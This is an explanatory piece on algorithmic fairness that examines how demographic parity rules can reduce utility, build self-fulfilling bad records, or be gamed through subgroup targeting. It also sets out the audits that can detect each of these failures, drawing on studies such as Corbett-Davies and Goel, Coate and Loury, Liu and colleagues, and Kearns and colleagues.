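In their later review, Corbett-Davies and Goel argued that parity can harm both groups. In Broward County, police rearrested 21 per cent of black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants for violent offences. To equalise detention rates, a court would have to detain some low-risk white defendants and release some high-risk black defendants. If people mostly commit violent crimes within their own communities, black residents would suffer much of the harm from those releases. The argument depends on the single cut-off being right for each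 community. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that it sometimes isn't, for example when lending more to a poorer group would improve the distribution of wealth over time.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, an expanded version of the review, that rules limiting disparities typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies. Roughly, this means that a different policy would do better on every goal the decision maker is trying to balance. An employer that wants strong recruits and more recruits from S may therefore do better by pursuing both goals directly than by fixing the selection rates.

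### When the records understate S

All these estimates of lost utility rely on recorded outcomes or scores. If the records make S look worse than it is, they also exaggerate the loss from parity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues raise this problem about their own data, which record arrests. Heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could make black people more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same crime. The researchers consider this less serious for violent crime, because the racial make-up of the people arrested is similar to that of the offenders victims report.

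Errors in the records can change the result of this test. In the earlier example of two groups of 100, the second group might really have 60 qualified people, the same as the first, but an unfair assessor might have marked 20 of them as unqualified. According to the records, accepting 60 people from each group would then mean accepting 20 unqualified people, though all of those accepted may in fact be qualified.

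However, that result requires the decision maker to find the right 20 people. The records list 60 people in the second group as unqualified, but 20 of them are qualified. If the decision maker picks 20 of the 60 at random, about 7 will be qualified and 13 will not. Parity corrects an unfair record well only if the decision maker can still tell who in the group is better qualified.

*Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) gives a more recent estimate of the loss in utility, based on a simulation of hiring. An employer has up to 20 places and 60 candidates, split equally between two groups. It pays for each assessment and then hires some of the candidates it has assessed. True quality follows the same distribution in both groups, but the employer sees lower scores for one of them. With a bias factor of 0.7, for instance, a candidate from that group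 whose true quality is 50 gets a score of 35.

Without a fairness rule, the employer in this case hired about ten more people from the favoured group than from the other. The employer's utility is the total value of the people hired minus the cost of assessing candidates. Requiring parity, meaning equal expected numbers of hires from each group, reduced this utility by less than 6 per cent when it was measured by the scores. When Aminian and colleagues measured it by true quality instead, parity increased it at every level of bias they tried.

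This is good evidence that parity can raise utility instead of reducing it when scores are biased, but the model gives parity two advantages. It assumes that the groups are equally good, which a real employer and its critics are likely to disagree about. It also shrinks every score in the disadvantaged group by the same proportion, so the scores still rank the members of that group perfectly. The best parity rule in the model adds a fixed amount to one group's scores and subtracts it from the other's. An employer whose scores rank the wrong members of S highest would not get the same benefit.

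Parity also worked less well when the bias was severe. Candidates from the disadvantaged group then looked so weak that the employer could leave places empty to keep the numbers equal. For such cases, Aminian and colleagues suggest a quota below one half, which reduces the loss measured by the scores.

### Checking each group separately

To test for reduced utility, an auditor has to look at who succeeded within each group. The simplest check is to compare success rates among the people selected. In the engineering example, 30 per cent of those selected from S prove strong at interview, compared with 70 per cent of the others selected. This 40-point difference has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 16 points, so a single round of hiring is enough to detect a problem this large.

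A difference in success rates between groups may indicate a problem, but it doesn't prove that the employer chose badly. Suppose an employer accepts everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of success. In one group, half of those accepted have a 50 per cent chance and half have a 90 per cent chance, so on average 70 per cent succeed. In the other group, half have a 50 per cent chance and half have a 60 per cent chance, so on average 55 per cent succeed. The success rates differ even though the employer applied the same standard to both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of "infra-marginality", because averages reflect people far above the cut-off as well as those near it. An auditor with enough data should compare the people in each group who only just passed.

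Comparing each group's success rate with its own base rate is more revealing. Half of the candidates in S are strong, so a lottery would have produced about 20 strong interviewees from S, but the employer's rule produced 12. Outside S, a lottery would have produced about 80, and the rule produced 112. A rule that does worse than a lottery within a group is relying on a trait that is negatively associated with being a strong candidate in that group, however well the rule works elsewhere.

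The auditor should then test predictive validity, or how well the score separates strong candidates from weak ones. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen strong candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen weak one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the employer gives economists a higher score than engineers, the AUC is 0.62 for all applicants, which looks modestly useful, but it is 0.70 outside S and 0.30 within S. An auditor who calculated only the overall figure would miss that the score is worse than guessing within S.

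In Broward County, by contrast, Corbett-Davies and Goel found an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Their model ranked people about equally well within each group, so the engineering problem does not explain the gap in detention rates there. The test cannot detect errors in the arrest records, because it relies on those same records.

Auditors also check calibration, which requires people with the same score to succeed equally often in every group. COMPAS passed this check for race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reported that among defendants with a score of seven, 60 per cent of white and 61 per cent of black defendants reoffended. COMPAS failed the check for sex, as the figures for men and women show, so a score that is calibrated across one set of groups may not be calibrated across others.

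A calibrated score can also be useless. In the running example, half the members of S are strong, so an employer that gave each of them a 50 per cent chance of being strong would have perfectly calibrated scores for S. But it could not tell them apart, and under parity it would have to choose among them by lottery. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, in which a bank judges people by their neighbourhood and ignores their own income and credit history. An auditor who reports calibration should also report the AUC for each group.

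All of these checks need a reliable measure of outcomes. If the same managers choose the recruits and later rate them, a manager's low opinion of S can affect both the selection and the ratings. The auditor should prefer an outcome that leaves less room for opinion, much as crime researchers prefer arrests for violence to arrests for minor drug offences. If no such outcome exists, the auditor can recalculate how much parity reduces utility under several assumptions about how far the records understate the performance of S.

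### Applicants who have no outcome

The harder practical problem is that the employer does not know how the people it rejected would have performed. In the engineering example, it knows the outcomes of 40 members of S, of whom 12 are strong, but not those of the other 160. If all 160 are weak, the base rate in S is 6 per cent. If all are strong, it is 86 per cent. This range is so wide that the employer cannot tell whether its rule beats a lottery.

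The employer cannot detect the mistake from the interviewees alone either. All 40 from S are economists, so it has no engineers from S to compare them with. More rounds under the same rule would add more economists, and the employer still would not learn how the engineers compare.

Researchers often restrict the analysis to people whose outcomes they know. Corbett-Davies and colleagues included only defendants who were arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest. Their estimates therefore leave out people who stayed in jail. If judges had released only the safest members of one group, that group would look safer in the data than it was, and the estimate of how much parity reduces utility would change.

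Another approach is to look for rejected people's outcomes elsewhere. The credit study by Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account known to the credit agency, so its data could include an outcome for someone whom one lender refused but another accepted. An employer might similarly learn how rejected applicants performed at other firms, but performance in a different job is an imperfect guide, and the employer would still have no data on people whom every firm rejected.

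The most direct solution is to select a few people at random from those the rule rejected. In S, the rejected applicants are 100 engineers, of whom 70 are strong, and 60 economists, of whom about 18 are strong, so about 88 of the 160, or 55 per cent, are strong. If the employer interviewed 40 of them at random, it would expect to find 22 strong candidates, compared with 12 among the 40 its rule selected. The difference is 25 points, just larger than the margin of error of about 21.

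Forty extra interviews would add a fifth to the employer's interviewing costs. The same experiment would be much riskier for a lender or a court, which would have to make loans it expects to lose or release people it considers dangerous. Sampling only people close to the cut-off would limit the risk but reveal little about the rest. In the engineering example, such a sample might contain no engineers. An employer that never samples the people it rejects will know only that it found 12 strong candidates among 40 from S, and its managers may take that as a fair picture of the group.

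## Testing for self-fulfilling prophecy: does parity build a bad record?

If managers assume that a sample with 12 strong candidates out of 40 is representative of S, they will conclude that 30 per cent of the group is strong, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Half the candidates outside S are also strong, but in the employer's record the figure for them is 70 per cent. The second failure that Dwork and colleagues describe starts from a record like this, which seems to show that there is no point in "wasting" resources on S.

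Parity does not prevent this, because the employer can fill its 40 places for S with any mixture of strong and weak candidates. The selection rate for S is 20 per cent and the impact ratio is 1 in every row of the table.

| How the employer chooses from S | Strong candidates among the 40, on average | Record for S |
|---|---|---|
| Picks weak candidates on purpose | 0 | 0% |
| Prefers economists, as in the earlier example | 12 | 30% |
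| Picks at random | 20 | 50% |
| Prefers engineers | 28 | 70% |
| Picks only strong candidates | 40 | 100% |

Dwork and colleagues mention three forms of the failure. In the deliberate form, a vendor chooses the "wrong" members of S to build a bad track record for the group. They call this senseless because the vendor also hurts itself. An employer that could have found 28 strong candidates in S but deliberately chose none of them would waste 28 of its 200 interviews.

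The careless form does not require malice. A vendor picks members of S at random but chooses carefully among everyone else. The resulting 50 per cent record for S accurately describes the group, and looks bad only beside the 70 per cent that careful selection produced elsewhere. In the third form, a firm knows that its interview numbers will be audited, so it invites enough minority candidates without looking for the best ones.

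### From a bad record to fewer interviews

The mistake in all three cases is to treat the record as the base rate. The two are linked by a simple formula:

base rate = record × selection rate ÷ selection rate among strong candidates

For S this gives 0.30 × 0.20 ÷ 0.12, or 0.5. For everyone else it gives 0.70 × 0.20 ÷ 0.28, which is also 0.5. The two groups could be equally good despite their different records, because the employer's rule is worse at finding strong candidates in S. The employer knows the first two numbers on the right-hand side but not the third, and may be tempted to ignore it.

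Suppose the next 1,000 applicants are like the last 1,000, but the employer no longer has to meet parity. It divides its 200 interviews in proportion to the number of strong candidates it expects in each group, which its records put at 60 in S and 560 outside. S gets about 19 interviews instead of 40, and the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.42. If the employer still prefers economists, about 6 of the 19 will be strong, close to the earlier 30 per cent. An employer that cared only about its success rate would interview nobody from S, and would then get no results from S with which to correct its estimate.

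Allowing for sampling error doesn't solve the problem. With 40 interviews, the 95 per cent margin of error around 30 per cent is about 14 points, so even the top of the range is well below 50 per cent. More rounds under the same rule would make the employer more certain of the wrong figure.

For the prophecy to fulfill itself, someone must record results by group, or by something that reveals the group. Software can do this without any manager forming an opinion. A hiring model retrained on the interview results would predict poor performance for applicants whose data resemble those of members of S, even if the employer had deleted the group field. Whoever uses the results must also overlook how the employer chose the interviewees. Finally, the employer must keep choosing them the same way, because interviewing engineers from S would soon produce a different record.

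The last condition is that the employer must be free to act on the record. While parity binds a decision, the employer cannot exclude S from it. The record can still harm S through decisions that the rule doesn't cover, such as the job offer after the interview, the choices of another firm that sees the results, or a later decision to scrap the rule because "it didn't work". A permanent parity rule that covered every stage would prevent the exclusion, but not the poor selection.

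### Interviews held for the count

The interview audit is the most plausible of the three forms, because a wasted interview costs a firm much less than a bad hire. But Dwork and colleagues offer little evidence for it. They say that it "apparently occurs" at certain firms and cite a private communication from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky.

Its effect appears one stage later. If the employer in the running example offers jobs to half of the strong candidates it interviews, it makes 6 offers to members of S and 56 to the others. The impact ratio falls from 1 at the interview stage to 0.43 at the offer stage, and a firm that wants to explain the gap in offers can point to the interview results.

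An interview can also be a formality. Wells Fargo, a US bank, required interviewers for many well-paid jobs to see a diverse set of candidates. In May 2022 The New York Times reported allegations by current and former employees that managers had interviewed women and non-white candidates for jobs they had already promised to other people. The bank paused the rule the following month to review it.

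A sham interview produces no information about the candidate. But in a summary table, 40 interviews with no offers look the same whether the candidates were weak or the jobs were already filled. Managers can therefore easily build a bad record through sham interviews, even if they only want to satisfy a rule and don't mean to discredit anyone.

### When people respond to the record

So far, half of S has remained strong, and only the employer's belief was wrong. A prophecy is self-fulfilling in the full sense when people change in response to it. If good candidates from S rarely get the better jobs, fewer people in S have a reason to pay for training, and the employer's low opinion of the group becomes correct.

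Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked whether an equal-rate rule would break this loop. Their model has two groups with the same costs of training. Employers see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker has trained. They gain x_q by putting a qualified worker in the better job and lose x_u by putting an unqualified one there. If p is the chance that a worker is qualified, given the group and the test result, the employer gives the worker the better job when p·x_q is at least (1 − p)·x_u. A low opinion of a group lowers p for each of its members, so they need a better test result to get that job.

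Workers compare the cost of training with what it does for their chances. Let w be the value of the better job and s the test result the employer demands. Training is worthwhile when it costs no more than

w × [F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

where F_u(s) and F_q(s) are the shares of unqualified and qualified workers who score below s. The bracket is the increase in the chance of promotion that training brings.

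A simplified version with invented numbers shows how two identical groups can end up unequal. The better job is worth $40,000. In each group, 20 per cent of people can train for $5,000, another 50 per cent for $20,000, and the remaining 30 per cent for $50,000. Trained workers get a high test result a quarter of the time and a middling one otherwise. Untrained workers get a middling result a quarter of the time and a low one otherwise. The employer gains as much from promoting a trained worker as it loses from promoting an untrained one, so it promotes anyone who is more likely than not to be trained.

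If the employer believes that 70 per cent of a group has trained, a worker with a middling result is 88 per cent likely to have trained, and the employer promotes people with that result. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 25 to 100 per cent, which is worth $30,000, so 70 per cent train, as the employer believed. If the employer believes that only 20 per cent has trained, a worker with a middling result is 43 per cent likely to have trained, and the employer promotes only people with high results. Training then raises the chance of promotion from zero to 25 per cent, which is worth $10,000, so 20 per cent train, again as the employer believed.

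If the employer holds the low belief about S and the high one about everyone else, who outnumber S by four to one, it promotes 5 per cent of S and 77.5 per cent of the others. When a parity rule obliges it to equalise the rates, its best option with these numbers is to raise the rate for S to 77.5 per cent. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, call the two possible results "benign" and "patronising". In the benign case, the employer comes to expect the same of both groups and uses the same standard for both. Training is then worth $30,000 to members of S too, and 70 per cent of them train.

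In the patronising case, the employer still has a low opinion of S. To reach the required rate, it promotes everyone in S with a high or middling result and five in eight of those with a low result. An untrained member of S now has a 72 per cent chance of promotion, so training adds only 28 points and is worth $11,250. Only the 20 per cent with cheap training get trained. Parity holds and the employer's low opinion is accurate, although nobody deliberately chose weaker candidates over stronger ones.

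Coate and Loury prove that an equal-rate rule must eliminate the negative belief in some circumstances, but that in others, which they consider equally plausible, the belief survives or gets worse. If one group really starts with a disadvantage, the rule can widen the difference in performance. They conclude that rewarding workers directly for advancement would be more reliable than forcing employers to promote them. The result depends on the model ending at promotion, so that an untrained worker who gets the better job keeps its full value.

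### Parity at the point of entry

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, change that assumption and reach a more hopeful conclusion. Workers in their model first enter a temporary labour market, where firms must hire equal shares of both groups. They then move to a permanent market, where firms hire whomever they like based on past results. In the running example, parity would apply to interviews or traineeships but not to permanent jobs.

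Each worker has an individual reputation, and each group has a collective one, which is the share of its members who have recently produced good results. A better collective reputation lowers the cost of training for the group's next members, for instance by improving their access to resources. Equal entry can therefore start a cycle of improvement. It gives more members of the disadvantaged group a chance to produce good results, which improves the group's reputation and lowers the cost of training for later members.

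Hu and Chen show that the permanent market then settles at a point where equal proportions of both groups do well. Firms there hire equally by choice, so the rule can end. Under particular market conditions, this outcome leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than group-blind hiring or hiring that uses group membership to guess at ability. In an earlier version, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017), they warned that the unequal outcomes of hiring without such a rule may be "immovable".

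This result differs from the patronising one because of the later market. A worker who gets in without skills still has to produce results, which takes more effort for the unqualified, so workers have a reason to train even when entry is easy. Hu and Chen also assume that the groups have the same distribution of ability. They don't model a firm that fills its entry quota with the wrong people, whose bad results would harm the reputation that the rule is supposed to repair.

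Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, make a starker case for parity. In their model an institution accepts a fixed number of people, always those with the highest scores, and those are exactly the people who will succeed. Its decisions contain no errors, so they satisfy equalised odds. Each group's average score μ then changes according to

next μ = (1 − α) × μ + β × (the group's acceptance rate)

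Here α is the share of their score that people lose each round, and β is the benefit of acceptance. A group with a slightly lower average gets fewer acceptances, falls further behind, and eventually gets none.

In their example there are 100 people in the protected group, 200 others and 50 places, with α at 0.5 and β at 5. Without parity, the protected group's average falls to zero while the others' average settles at 2.5. With parity, both averages settle at about 1.67. At that point the best people in each group are also the best people overall, so parity no longer conflicts with accuracy.

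Paaßen and colleagues say that the model is not necessarily realistic and only shows that such situations can exist. In the model, the average over all 300 people is about 1.67 with or without parity, so parity redistributes the benefit of acceptance without increasing it. A group's score also rises with its acceptance rate regardless of whom the institution accepts, so choosing the 50 worst candidates would help as much as choosing the 50 best. The model therefore rules out by assumption the failure that Dwork and colleagues describe.

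### When acceptance hurts the people accepted

A borrower who cannot repay a loan ends up with a default on file. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study this effect over a single round of lending. They add up the expected change in credit score over everyone who gets a loan and ask whether the group's average rises or falls. People who don't get a loan keep their score.

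In their simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150. Ten borrowers with an 80 per cent chance of repaying would gain 300 points between them on average, while ten with a 60 per cent chance would lose 150. A borrower's score rises on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank is usually more cautious, since it can lose the whole loan but gains only the interest. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it needs an 80 per cent chance of repayment to break even. A bank that only maximises profit will therefore not lower a group's average score in this model.

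Parity can lead a bank to lend past the borrower's break-even point. Liu and colleagues used the same 2003 credit scores as Hardt and colleagues, with 18 per cent of the population black and 82 per cent white. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, parity led it to lend so much to black borrowers that their average score fell. Equal opportunity did not have that effect. When a default cost ten times what the bank earned on a repaid loan, it lent so cautiously that none of the rules lowered the black group's average.

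The bank in this model always lends to the best-scoring members of each group, so even careful selection can produce a bad record if the required lending rate is too high. The employer in the running example doesn't have this problem, because S has 100 strong candidates for 40 interviews. The risk is greatest when the protected group is small and has a low base rate, because equalising lending rates then moves the small group most of the way to the large group's rate.

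Liu and colleagues find that in some settings equal opportunity harms the disadvantaged group where parity helps it. Equal opportunity can even lead the bank to lend the group less than it would with no rule. They also find that parity is less likely to do harm when the bank underestimates the group, since some of the extra loans then go to people who were always able to repay.

### Equal at a higher level or a lower one

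An institution can equalise two selection rates by rejecting qualified people from the better-off group or by accepting unqualified people from the other. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, show that the choice affects later outcomes. In their model, the institution can see exactly who is qualified and has no limit on places. Without a parity rule, it accepts all the qualified people and nobody else.

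The institution's choice of method depends on the sizes of the groups and the cost of errors. If the better-off group has 800 members and S has 200, the institution will accept unqualified members of S unless each one costs it more than four times what a qualified person brings in. If they cost more than that, it will turn away qualified people from the larger group instead.

After each round, some qualified people stay qualified and some unqualified people become qualified. Both shares depend on how many qualified and unqualified people the institution accepted from their group. Mouzannar and colleagues assume that both groups respond in the same way, then compare two situations.

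In the first case, the groups would have become equal without any rule. Rejecting qualified people does not prevent this, but the institution gains nothing and may lose. Accepting unqualified people may stop the groups from becoming equal, or it may help them get there faster. If it speeds this up enough, the institution ends up better off in the long run than it would have been without parity.

In the second situation, which they consider more realistic, the groups would have stayed unequally qualified without parity. If staying qualified is easier than becoming qualified, rejecting qualified people from the better-off group almost always leads to equality, but it leaves the level of qualification no higher than before and possibly lower. Accepting unqualified people from the other group may not lead to equality, but when it does, the population ends up at least as well qualified as it would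 have been otherwise. An organisation that adopts parity to close a gap should therefore say which of the two it intends to do.

These models give different results mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how selection affects people. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) put the two opposing assumptions into one model in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* Acceptance may give people a "leg-up" through money, experience or encouragement. It may also cause a "lack of motivation", because people who have already succeeded see less need to make an effort.

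Suppose qualified people look the same to the decision maker whichever group they belong to, and so do unqualified people, but one group finds it harder to become or stay qualified. Parity and equal opportunity then each narrow the long-run gap if the leg-up effect is stronger than the lack-of-motivation effect, and widen it if the lack-of-motivation effect is stronger. If the groups would have become equally qualified without either rule but show their qualifications differently, for instance because a test suits one of them better, imposing either rule makes them unequal. These results apply where the model has only one long-run outcome.

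Zhang and colleagues also ran the model on the credit data with invented responses to each decision. When the leg-up from acceptance was stronger than the loss of motivation, parity generally brought the repayment rates of black and white borrowers closer together than equal opportunity did. But the credit scores come from a single point in time, so the simulation cannot show which effect is stronger among real borrowers. Anyone assessing a particular parity rule needs to know that most. Where acceptance does reduce motivation, Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the rule with support for the people accepted.

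### Hiring quotas in US police departments

US courts once imposed racial hiring quotas on many city police departments, so we can see what a required rate did in practice. A quota is cruder than parity among applicants because it directly sets a group's share of new recruits. McCrary (2007), in *The Effect of Court-Ordered Hiring Quotas on the Composition and Quality of Police*, estimated that the court orders raised the share of African Americans among new officers by 14 percentage points.

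McCrary found no apparent effect of the litigation on city crime rates. Arrests per crime fell slightly, as did the share of black people among those arrested for serious offences. Black applicants had scored substantially lower than white applicants on the entrance examinations, so someone who took those scores as the measure of a good officer would have expected policing to get worse.

This counts against the fear that imposed rates must lead to visibly poor performance, but it doesn't show that departments chose well. Crime depends on many things besides the quality of new recruits, who make up only a small part of a police force in any year, so a moderate decline in quality could go unnoticed. The fall in arrests per crime might reflect such a decline, or officers making fewer needless arrests. City-wide figures also can't show whether a department searched for the best black applicants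 or took whoever applied first.

### Comparing the people chosen with the people available

To detect the failure in a particular firm, an auditor needs to look more closely at who the firm could have chosen. The auditor can estimate the base rate in S by interviewing a random sample of the people the rule rejected, as described in the previous section, and use that estimate to begin to tell the three forms apart.

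If the employer had drawn its 40 interviewees from S by lottery, it would have found between 15 and 25 strong candidates about 95 per cent of the time. A result within that range, when 112 of the 160 other interviewees were strong, suggests that the employer chose carefully among everyone else but not within S. The running example has only 12 strong candidates from S, which is below the range, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain it. Either the employer's rule mistakenly favours weaker candidates in S, or the employer chose them on purpose.

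An auditor can't tell from the numbers alone whether the employer made an honest mistake about the group or chose differently in S, but can often find out by rerunning the selection. The auditor applies to S the rule the employer used for everyone else and compares the resulting list with the people the employer actually invited. In the running example, the preference for economists produces the same result in S as the employer's own choices, so the explanation is an honest mistake about the group. If the rule would have found 28 strong candidates and the employer found 12, the employer must have chosen differently in S and should be able to explain why.

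When people make the choices, there may be no written rule to rerun, but the auditor can look at how much effort went into each search. Suppose recruiters read all 800 applications from outside S before inviting 160 people, but read only the first 40 of 200 from S and invited everyone whose application they read. Both selection rates are 20 per cent, but the recruiters read five applications per invitation outside S and only one per invitation in S. Most applicant-tracking software would record this difference. The auditor should compare effort per applicant, because a smaller group will take fewer hours in total.

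Dates are the best evidence of sham interviews. An interview held after the employer had made someone else an offer, or agreed that person's salary, could hardly have led to a job. The auditor can count such interviews in each group and recalculate the impact ratio without them. If 10 of the 40 interviews in S came too late and none of the other 160 did, the rates for real interviews are 15 per cent in S and 20 per cent in the other group, and the ratio drops from 1 to 0.75. The auditor can also check whether candidates from S met the people who would make the decision.

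None of these checks would detect the patronising outcome in Coate and Loury's model. In the example with the $40,000 job, the employer promotes every trained worker in both groups, so it satisfies both equal opportunity and parity. It also does better than a lottery by the same proportion in each group. Yet only 26 per cent of the people it promotes from S have trained, compared with 90 per cent of those it promotes from the other group. The problem is how many people train, and an auditor can learn from that figure only by tracking it over several years.

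An auditor can estimate the effect of acceptance by comparing people who just passed the cut-off with people who just failed. They were nearly alike beforehand, so a later difference in their skills or earnings is probably due to the decision. If the people who just passed do better, the leg-up is probably stronger, at least near the cut-off. The comparison misses people who have not yet applied and are deciding whether to train. For them, the auditor needs to know how many members of S took the relevant courses before and after the parity rule, preferably alongside the same figures from a similar place without the rule.

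## Testing for subset targeting: which members are reached, and what happens next?

The tests for reduced utility and self-fulfilling prophecy compare S as a whole with everyone else. Suppose S consists of two halves with 100 members each, and the employer interviews 40 strong candidates from S, all from the same half. Parity would hold, and the employer would do very well on tests of success rates, but the selection rate would be 40 per cent in one half and zero in the other. The 50 strong candidates in the excluded half would have no chance of an interview.

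Dwork and colleagues warn that a vendor can exploit subset targeting in many ways, such as selecting only the members of S it wants, or showing everyone the same thing at the same rate and then sorting people by how they respond.

A lottery would take all 40 interviewees from one half of S less than once in a trillion tries, so a split that extreme must come from the employer's rule. The employer may not have intended it, since a rule that rejects applicants with long commutes could produce the split even if the employer didn't know that half of S lives across the river.

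### The HIV and AIDS example

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the danger with an advertiser that wants to reach people with HIV, who are a protected group. A parity rule prevents the advertiser from showing them its advertisement at a higher rate than anyone else. But the advertiser cares most about people whose infection has progressed to AIDS, and the rule sets no separate limit for them.

Suppose that in a population of 100,000, 1,000 people have HIV and 50 of those have AIDS. The network shows the advertisement to all 50 people with AIDS, to none of the other 950 people with HIV, and to 4,950 of the 99,000 people without HIV. The advertisement reaches 5 per cent of people with HIV and 5 per cent of people without it, so parity holds exactly even though the advertiser has reached everyone with AIDS.

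A company could instead use the same 5,000 people as a list of customers to avoid. It would exclude everyone with AIDS and lose only 5 per cent of its customers without HIV. The loss is this small because few people with HIV in the example have AIDS. If half of them did, the company would have to turn away half of its customers without HIV to keep parity. Small subgroups are therefore the easiest to target in this way, and an auditor is also most likely to overlook them.

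### Equal exposure, unequal response

Parity can also hold for who sees an advertisement but fail for who responds to it. Suppose a lender's advertisement reaches 20 per cent of the 10,000 people in S and 20 per cent of the 40,000 people outside S. Of those who see it, 10 per cent in S click on it, compared with 0.5 per cent outside S.

| Stage | S | Everyone else | Rate for S ÷ rate for others |
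|---|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 8,000 of 40,000 (20%) | 1 |
| Click on it | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 40 of 40,000 (0.1%) | 20 |

Members of S are a fifth of the audience but account for 200 of the 240 clicks, or 83 per cent. The lender can then offer a higher interest rate to everyone who clicked, without finding out who belongs to S, and members of S will be 20 times as likely as other people to get the worse offer.

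In the version that Dwork and colleagues describe, the advertiser creates the difference by showing its ad to members of S who are likely to want the product and to people outside S who are very unlikely to. A product that appeals more to S would have the same effect even if the network chose the audience at random.

An auditor can separate these two explanations by comparing the people who saw the advertisement with those who didn't, within each group. If the people who saw it were unusually interested in such products within S but unusually uninterested outside S, the network used opposite rules for the two groups. If both audiences were typical of their groups, the difference came from the product, and the auditor should look at what the lender did with the clicks. Either way, the auditor needs the final terms for each group as well as the exposure rates.

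An advertiser can also drive people away by choosing a message they will respond badly to. Dwork and colleagues imagine a vendor that replaces an ordinary loan advertisement with a hostile message and sends it to a market segment containing 90 per cent of S but only 10 per cent of everyone else. The vendor thus drives away most of S while losing few other people. Parity of exposure would rule out that plan, but it would still allow a message that offends only members of S, because the vendor could show it to everybody.

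### Fair by race, fair by sex

The most influential study of the problem, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), named it after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In the paper's example, half the population is black and half white, and half of each race is male. A classifier accepts all the black men and white women and nobody else. It accepts 50 per cent of each race and 50 per cent of each sex, so it passes an audit of either attribute even though it rejects every black woman and every white man.

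The employer in the running example could do something less obvious. Suppose half of S and half of the other applicants are women.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Outside S | 60 of 400 (15%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

All the totals show parity, but no woman from S gets an interview. If S is a racial group, the calculation New York City requires would reveal this, because it covers each combination of race and sex. It would miss the same pattern in a combination of race and age.

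To measure unfairness to a group, Kearns and colleagues multiply the group's share of the population by the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. For women in S this is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. A system passes if the result is no more than a limit, γ, for every group in a chosen collection.

The weighting by size is necessary because nobody can estimate the selection rate of a tiny group accurately. But it also means that excluding a small group entirely produces a low score. If the employer interviewed none of 20 applicants with a particular disability, the score would be 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004. A group of 500 whose rate was 2 percentage points from the average would score 0.01. An auditor who uses the measure should therefore also report each group's selection rate.

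### Searching for the worst-treated group

An auditor can check two attributes by reading the table, but with many attributes the auditor has to search for groups with unequal selection rates. Kearns and colleagues show that this search is a prediction problem. In their example, someone who knows only an applicant's race or only the applicant's sex can guess the decision no better than a coin toss, while someone who knows both will always guess correctly. More generally, if protected attributes help to predict who is accepted, some group defined by those attributes has an unequal selection rate.

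Auditors can therefore train an ordinary model to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone, and then examine the people with unusually high or low predictions. They don't need the system's code or its other inputs. When few people are accepted, the model should predict each person's chance of acceptance rather than a yes or no. In the running example, "no" is the best guess even for men in S, so a yes/no model would find nothing.

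The connection with prediction also explains why no method can guarantee finding an unfair group quickly. Computer scientists already knew that finding the best predictor of certain simple kinds can take impossibly long in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing has the same difficulty, even for groups defined by plain combinations such as "female, over 50 and disabled". Under standard assumptions, there are populations for which no algorithm can always find an unfair group in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

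An auditor can check every possible group when an employer records only a few attributes. If a group definition can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes/no attributes, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible definitions, and a computer can check them all quickly. With 30 attributes there are about 200 trillion, so the auditor has to rely on search methods that usually work. If a search finds a badly treated group, the auditor can confirm the result by counting outcomes in that group, but such a group may still exist even if the search finds none.

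### A contest between two algorithms

Kearns and colleagues also use the search to train fairer systems, through a contest between two algorithms called the "Learner" and the "Auditor". The Learner starts with a decision rule that makes as few errors as possible. The Auditor finds the group that the rule treats most unequally, and the Learner then produces a new rule with a penalty for unfairness to that group. In each later round, the Learner accounts for every group found so far, and the Auditor examines the average of all the rules up to that point. The final system decides each case with a rule drawn at random from those the Learner has produced.

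If both algorithms could solve their part of the problem perfectly, one version of the contest would provably get close to the most accurate system that meets the limit, in a manageable number of steps. The researchers tested a simpler version with a weaker guarantee. They used data on 1,994 US communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime. The Auditor could define groups by weighted combinations of 18 attributes, mostly racial statistics.

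The experiment equalised false positive rates, the share of low-crime communities that the system wrongly labelled high-crime. The method works for selection rates too, but these results don't show how much parity would reduce accuracy. Labelling every community low-crime would be wrong for 30 per cent of them. The contest produced a range of systems, from one with 12 per cent errors and an unfairness score of 0.025 to one with 21 per cent errors and no measured unfairness. A score of 0.025 could mean a 25-point difference for a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

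In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether fairness on each attribute separately is enough in practice, as it might be if real systems rarely produced checkerboards. They used the crime data and three other datasets, which covered bar examination results, students' grades and adults' incomes. They trained one set of systems to be fair on each attribute alone and another to be fair to subgroups. On three of the four datasets, the first set was much less fair to subgroups than the second. On the bar examination data, the two approaches gave similar results.

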